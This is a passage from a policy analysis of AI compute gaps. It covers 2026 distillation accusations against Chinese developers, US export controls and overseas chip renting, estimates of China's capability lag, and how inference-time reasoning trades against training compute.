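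The episode shows that a lead based on a secret method can shrink quickly, even when the followers know only its outline. Reasoning models spread similarly after OpenAI released o1. But neither case shows that copying can replace a large amount of compute, and Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt that it can.

Copying helps the leading developers too. They read the academic literature and can study every open model in detail, and OpenAI can read DeepSeek's published methods just as others can read OpenAI's. Researchers move both to and from the leading developers, and the richest companies can pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and their pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

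Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need to train a model with it. If that took three months, then at the recent rate the frontier would have moved by 3.5 ECI points in the meantime. Followers also need experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy finished methods.

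Epoch AI also considers whether developers with less compute might discover better methods themselves, which is the only way they could overtake the leaders. Having less compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that save it. A company planning an enormous training run may prefer a method it trusts, because it would lose more if the run failed. DeepSeek has contributed several well-known methods. But the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster.

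Distillation is therefore the only one of these possible sources of savings that clearly favours the follower. Economists have measured spillovers between firms in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value doesn't measure capability, but an effect of that size would offset little of a tenfold difference in compute.

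### The accusations of 2026

For much of 2026, American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February, OpenAI claimed in a letter to a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

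Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign. Another Anthropic report, in September, named seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives that report's figures.

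| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million (June and July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named, but Infobae gives no count |

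Lambert guesses that each exchange might contain 10,000 tokens. On that basis, DeepSeek's exchanges in the February report total 1.5 billion tokens, well under half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's come to about 130 billion, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Alibaba's would come to about 1.5 trillion.

Anthropic claims that some of the exchanges were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the two companies passed to Claude. It says Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers without being told. A developer could also keep such answers for training, but the number of exchanges does not show how many it kept.

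The American government made the same accusation on 8 September in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the developers' strategy for building models. They also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

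Chinese developers and officials reject much of this. Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). China's government accuses Washington of "hegemonism" and argues that American firms do similar things. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, an AI company that Anthropic named in September. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

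The best evidence from outside the companies comes from Reuters, whose reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times reported in November that these documents show Chinese researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies building software to automate the process. Government policies encourage distillation in manufacturing but contain no instruction to distil American models. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found researchers linked to the Chinese military doing the same for small, specialised models.

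The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to China's best models. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot settle the matter. SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger countermeasures, also calls Anthropic's counts unverified claims. On its chart, the best Chinese models went from about 3 ECI points behind to about 9 during 2025, although the alleged campaigns were already under way. Distillation did not close that gap, though it may have kept it from growing more.

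Some analysts compare the words and phrases that models overuse to guess whose outputs a model was trained on. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but is unsure how much weight to give it. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

Anthropic supports export controls on AI chips, so it has a stake in how this evidence is read. It argues that people wrongly treat the success of Chinese developers as proof that the controls have failed, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The second claim is barely true for a single transfer like DeepSeek's, since one server could train the student in days. It is truer of the largest campaign, where one pass over 1.5 trillion tokens would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about eleven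 days with a 32-billion-parameter student, and longer with a bigger one. That is still a tiny fraction of the compute a leading developer uses.

### Countermeasures and withheld models

Anthropic has built systems to detect traffic that looks like distillation, tightened its checks on certain kinds of account, and begun sharing information with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The American agencies go further, advising companies to subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. A customer who was wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

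Companies have limited legal protection against distillation. It is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. As of June, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against firms whose covert distillation campaigns amounted to theft of intellectual property.

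Better defences can push a follower to distil from an older model. Anthropic claims that Z.ai tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, found the defences too hard to get past, and turned to Opus 4.6 instead. But followers can also switch quickly to a new model when they have access to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

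A developer can cut off distillation completely by not releasing its best model. This happened briefly in June 2026, after the American government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over fears that China would use them. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic then withdrew both from public use worldwide. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

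A leading developer that withholds a model loses revenue that would have paid for more chips, so a company competing for customers has good reason to release its models. A company or state that meant to use its lead to gain power over rivals would have much less reason to do so. If it withheld its models, rivals could learn only from its earlier releases, and the several-fold saving from distillation would apply only to matching those older models.

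## China's developers as a test of restricted compute

No government has yet capped a frontier developer's share of compute, but the United States has come closest with export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China's developers employ strong researchers and read the same papers as their American rivals, so their models give some idea of what capable people can build when chips are scarce. Those models trail the best American ones by about half a year, a shorter lag than would be expected from most estimates of the compute gap.

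### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from 5 to 16. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, puts it at roughly 16 in late 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at roughly 10. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes a ratio of 5. The estimates differ in date and probably in what they count. A count of the chips in China, for example, leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

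Nobody trains a model on a whole country's chips, so company figures are more informative. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but those two are start-ups, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are much larger. The AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies overall spent around a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. It also tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies pay what compute would cost without the controls, spending four times as much would buy them about 6.4 times as much compute.

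Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some individual models. The table compares three Chinese models with leading American models released one to three months earlier. The predicted gaps use the range of slopes found earlier, from 3.5 to 6.5.

| Chinese model (operations) | American model (operations) | Compute ratio | Predicted gap in points | Actual gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 × 10^24) | o1, December 2024 (4 × 10^25) | 10 | 8 to 15 | 3 |
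| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 (1.5 × 10^25) | GPT-5, August 2025 (6.6 × 10^25) | 4.4 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (4.2 × 10^24) | GPT-5, August 2025 (6.6 × 10^25) | 16 | 10 to 18 | 5 |

The Chinese models matched the prediction or did much better, but the American compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its number for o1 a speculative guess. It assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the additional reasoning training took little compute. The GPT-5 figure is also speculative. The ratios also leave out compute used for experiments and for any teacher model.

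OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 139.6 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly fewer and scored 145.1. OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it gave away, and Moonshot released its model three months later. Still, Chinese developers do not seem to waste the compute they put into final training runs.

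### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Most published estimates of China's lag give the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI calculates this lag from the ECI. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own private tests in five areas, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two general indices shortly after its announcement in July.

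Other measurements cover only cyber operations. The UK AI Security Institute has published an estimate of the lag on cyber tasks, which NDTV reported. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate cyber index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, so such comparisons are also quite informative about China.

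| Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 (CAISI) | Tests in five areas | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
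| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Best Chinese models, late 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in early 2026, a gap that would normally take about seven months to cover. But the record score rose by almost 7 points between early February and late April, so the same gap then equaled only about four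 months.

The choice of benchmarks makes a larger difference. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old, but CAISI found V4 Pro closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. The Decoder says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one.

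Bloomberg Intelligence drew a much more favourable conclusion for China. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the firm put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. The percentage does not show how many months the gap would take to close. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

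By late November the Artificial Analysis index again showed a wide gap, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Artificial Analysis has changed its method since the summer, so this 18-point gap is not comparable with Kimi K3's placing in July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. In December Qian, a scholar at the AI policy research group GovAI, wrote that evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind.

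These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will take to match today's leader. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview scored about 161, and the trend in Chinese scores reaches that level in March 2027, eleven months after the launch. The same trend lines give a backward-looking lag of six months, so Mythos Preview was well ahead of the American trend. The eleven-month figure is a forecast, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

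### What the compute gap predicts

A 16-fold compute gap corresponds to 18 ECI points at a slope of 6.5. The frontier takes 15 months to gain that many points at its recent rate, and 80,000 Hours reports a similar estimate by researchers of about 13 months. The observed lag is six or seven months. The size of the mismatch depends heavily on both the compute ratio and the slope, as the table shows.

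| Compute ratio | Predicted lag, slope of 3.5 | Predicted lag, slope of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6.4 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 16 | 8 months | 15 months |

If the true slope is near 3.5, even a 16-fold compute gap predicts a lag less than two months longer than the observed one, which leaves little to explain. If it is near 6.5, a developer with about a third of the leader's compute would be expected to lag by 6.5 months. Then either something has given Chinese developers the equivalent of five times their compute, or the 16-fold ratio is wrong for the relevant companies.

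Changes over time loosely fit the idea that compute matters. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. But it lacks good data on total compute, and its figures for final training runs show the compute gap growing somewhat.

### What could shorten the lag

80,000 Hours attributes the missing months of lag to distillation. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap, and compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures are equivalent because lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so halving the lag from a 16-fold compute gap is the same as cutting that gap to fourfold. Distillation could plausibly save that much compute, since Epoch AI tentatively estimated a several-fold saving.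 But an estimate that credits distillation with everything the formula fails to explain also includes any error in the compute ratio or the slope.

Several writers think distillation matters less. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the blogger Beren (2026) agrees that a stronger model's answers help a model start learning to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, attributes this progress to Chinese developers' talent as well as to distillation and their skill in finding loopholes.

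Access to chips abroad is another explanation. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use foreign data centres to rent chips it could not legally import. 80,000 Hours reports that Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle and that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

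Chinese companies have found other ways to get American chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards for AI use. These cards fall just under the legal limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. That is small compared with the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025, so renting probably matters far more than smuggling. If all these channels doubled Chinese developers' compute, they would account for two to four months of lag. Those months cannot be added to the missing months if the 16-fold ratio already includes this compute.

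The compute gap between the leading companies may also be smaller than the gap between the countries. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold national gap to produce a lag of only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. If the leading American developer uses a tenth of American compute and its Chinese rival uses a fifth of China's, a 16-fold national gap becomes an eightfold gap between the two developers, which shortens the predicted lag by two to four months. Concentration of compute is a poor explanation for Z.ai's case, though, because Z.ai had so much less compute than Anthropic in 2025.

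Benchmark tuning may also make Chinese models look more capable than they are. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of V4 Pro's lag differ by about six months, but companies choose flattering comparisons for their own reports, and CAISI ran only one set of tests. For Kimi K3, the two indices differ by three to four months. Epoch AI's index relies less on the everyday coding and agent tasks that developers can most easily train for, so its lag of about five months is probably closer to the truth. Tuning can therefore explain why some lags are as short as one or two months, but it explains less of the difference between a predicted lag of 15 months and an ECI lag of six or seven.

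### The rule on overseas data centres

A U.S. Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of chips abroad. It requires licences for data centres outside the U.S. that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The threshold is equivalent to 750 H100s, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Reuters and the Financial Times. A cluster of that size would be enough for many experiments but not for a frontier model. At 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would need about seven months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which is almost two years old.

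Reuters reported the first effects a week later, in an article that The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

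Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and expects releases to be a year or more apart if it loses all access to computing power abroad. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe and from Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot has also begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use.

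These reports rest mostly on unnamed sources, and they are not yet evidence of the effects of having less compute. Z.ai's delay began before the rule could have had much effect, and Moonshot's is a forecast of what would happen after a complete loss of access. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Commerce Department guidance of 1 December gave some operators that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The department will decide case by case, so some of the capacity may stay available.

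### What would show that compute was the constraint

The rule affects some Chinese developers more than others, which allows a better test. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while others train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, China's leading chip designer. If compute is the constraint, the lags of Moonshot and Alibaba should grow more during 2027 than those of Z.ai and DeepSeek. If the developers' progress came mostly from distillation, those that lost access to American models should fall behind whether or not they kept their chips.

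The slopes used above imply that a developer that lost half its compute would fall a further two to four months behind, and one that lost three-quarters would fall a further four to eight. Moonshot's warning of a six-month delay is within the second range. If the lag stayed at six or seven months through 2027 despite strict enforcement, that would suggest that rented chips had mattered little or that domestic chips had replaced them.

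The two American measures should also affect different kinds of release. Chan told Lin that defences against distillation mainly slow post-training, which developers use to improve an existing model between flagships, while the loss of foreign compute slows the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 would be better evidence of the effect of restricted compute than a weak update to an existing model would be. But Z.ai's source blamed both measures for the delay to a single flagship, so their effects may be hard to separate.

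Domestic chips complicate the test. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. It expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan says the real benchmark will be models that Chinese developers train entirely on domestic chips.

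### How far the comparison applies to a cap

Unlike a working cap, import controls leak, and governments enforce them unevenly. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect China's own chip industry. The observed lag therefore results from a partial restriction, and a strict one would probably produce a longer lag.

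Chinese developers would have less compute even without the controls, because they have less money to spend. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the controls raise the price of compute by 60%, which adds one to three months of lag, while the fourfold gap in spending adds four to eight. These figures understate the effect of the controls if Chinese companies would have spent more had they been free to buy the best chips.

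Differences between the countries other than access to chips could also lengthen the lag. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian. She argues that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data do little to make up for its shortage of chips. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Abundant electricity is of limited use without chips to power.

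The lag also measures only the quality of the best model. RAND argues that compute matters more for how many copies of a model a country can run, which it compares to the size of an economy's workforce. With a tenth of the compute, China could run roughly a tenth as many copies. A developer whose model is six months behind might be much further behind in the total work its models can do.

The most important difference is that export controls restrict the followers, whereas a cap on compute share would restrict the leaders. Under export controls, Chinese developers can learn from American models built with far more compute, and Nvidia sells the chips it cannot sell in China to other buyers, most of them American. Under a cap, followers would have a smaller gap to close, but the models they learn from would also improve more slowly. China's experience suggests that a developer with much less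 compute can stay within about half a year of an unrestricted leader, at least while it can rent chips and study the leader's models. It doesn't show how far a capped leader could get ahead of rivals with the same allowance.

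## Compute spent on reasoning, in training and in use

A developer without enough compute for a larger training run can use more compute on each question instead. Its model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use this extra compute well, and until recently this stage of training took relatively little compute. Models have improved greatly this way without much growth in their final training runs, so the size of a run has become a weaker guide to capability.

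### More compute per question

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes training-time scaling, which sets the size of the model and the amount of training text, from test-time scaling, which spends extra compute on a particular query. Each token a model writes takes about two operations per parameter in use, so reasoning for ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute. Running several copies of a model on one question uses still more. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the multi-agent research tool built on Claude uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat.

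The benefit of repeated attempts follows from a short formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on a test, it would solve about 65% of them at least once in ten attempts. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but more attempts wouldn't help it. Results on real tests fall between these cases. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about eleven across the two runs.

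A model can also search, which means exploring many partial solutions and continuing the most promising. Search greatly improved AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives its rating as 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On that scale, a player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten games for each one lost. The trained network was about as good as a professional without search, and search made it far better than any human.

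Generating more answers helps only if something can pick out the good ones. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simple system that draws several answers and uses a judge to choose between them. Spending extra compute on inference worked better than spending it on training when the judge was accurate and the task fairly easy, but the advantage shrank as tasks got harder. Mathematics and programming suit this approach because a computer can often check an answer.

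In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, measured the gains from longer reasoning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised scores from about 20% to about 80% for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the AIME mathematics competition, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Other combinations of model and test levelled off sooner.

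### How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason

Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards attempts whose answers a computer has verified as correct. According to Epoch AI, this process raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 10% to 71% over 8,000 rounds, using about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training.

Much of the gain from reasoning training comes from the model learning to use longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built from. With chains of thought of equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better, but it could productively use chains about 30 times as long, and most of its improvement came from this extra length. The longer reasoning uses more of the developer's compute every time someone asks a question.

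Further reinforcement learning has smaller effects. In OpenAI's published results for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the gain from the same increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much inference. He confirmed this on o3, which had about ten times o1's reinforcement learning and matched o1's scores with a third of the tokens. Reinforcement learning is slow because the model gets feedback on whether it was right only after a whole chain of reasoning.

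The gains also have a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates to an S-shaped curve:

gain = largest possible gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the reinforcement learning compute, M is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. If B were 1, compute of ten times M would give 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase would add only eight percentage points.

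Developers could still scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute used for pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two stages are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected one or two more jumps after GPT-5 from reinforcement learning that added little to total compute. The record ECI score has kept rising at about 14 points a year, but that doesn't show whether he was right, because the score also includes gains from longer reasoning.

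### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

The usual estimates of how much inference is needed to make up for a smaller training run predate reasoning models. Ord cites a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI. Both imply that a model needs about 1,000 times as much inference to match the effect of 100 times as much training. The 2023 analysis also estimates that ten times the inference is equivalent to between three and ten times the pre-training. The table applies these rates to models with less training compute than a rival's.

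| Rival's advantage in training compute | Extra inference needed, most favourable rate | Extra inference needed, 1,000 for 100 | Extra inference needed, least favourable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 32 times | 125 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | about 16,000 times |

The bottom row may be out of reach, because gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten.

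The ARC-AGI results allow a rough check of the older rule on newer models. Under the ECI formula, going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope takes 13 points. Gaining 13 points would take about 8 times the training compute at a slope of 6.5, or about 43 times at a slope of 3.5. Under the older rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 22 times the training compute, which is within that range.

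Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and another with 10^25. At the middle rate, the second developer's model must do 32 times its usual work on each question to match the first. If developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, the second model has about a third as many parameters, so each token takes about a third as much compute. The second developer therefore uses about ten times as much compute per question as the first. With a tenth as many chips for inference, it could answer about a hundredth as many questions at the same quality.

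Whether this trade saves compute overall depends on how many questions the model answers. If the larger model uses a trillion parameters for each token and 5,000 tokens for each answer, it needs 10^16 operations per answer and the smaller model needs 10^17. The smaller model's developer saved 9 × 10^25 operations in training, and a billion questions would use up that saving. A company with a billion users could reach that number within days, while a state that wanted answers to a few hundred important problems never would. The larger developer can also let its model reason for longer, so extra inference closes the gap only if the larger developer doesn't also use more, or if its gains from doing so level off first.

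Developers who expect to use a lot of inference may train their models differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a single law relating model size, amount of training text and number of attempts to results from 106 small models. One attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters uses as much compute as 70 attempts by a model with one billion. For a fixed amount of inference compute, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Models they trained to test this prediction did better than conventional ones. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation.

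### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the different returns to compute in pre-training and post-training. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and an equally good model would have taken $20 million and $2 million with the new methods.

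OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of good data, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

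At a slope of 6.5, a ninefold cut in training compute should lower a model's ECI score by about 14 points, but in Epoch AI's illustration it doesn't lower performance at all. The relationship between compute and performance still held for pre-training, though. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on or above it. This strengthens the suspicion that Mertens and colleagues, who placed GPT-4.5 well below their own trend, overestimated its compute. Training compute still predicts performance among models that developers made in the same way, but it predicts much less well when one model has had reasoning training and another hasn't.

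Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Over the whole period, that rate would amount to more than fiftyfold growth.

Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary. Reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to parity in eight months. After that, any further increase would take as much compute as a larger run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-5. It also thought that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Ord's figures imply that tripling reinforcement learning compute is only about as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by 1.4. The two estimates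 may describe different stages, since the first use of reinforcement learning made long reasoning possible and later increases only improved it.

OpenAI's total research spending rose as its training runs got smaller. Epoch AI put the company's compute budget for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

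### What a count of training operations leaves out

Most laws that single out powerful models do so by training compute. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's law sets it at 10^26. In an essay written with staff from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that such counts worked when pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total but have since become less reliable.

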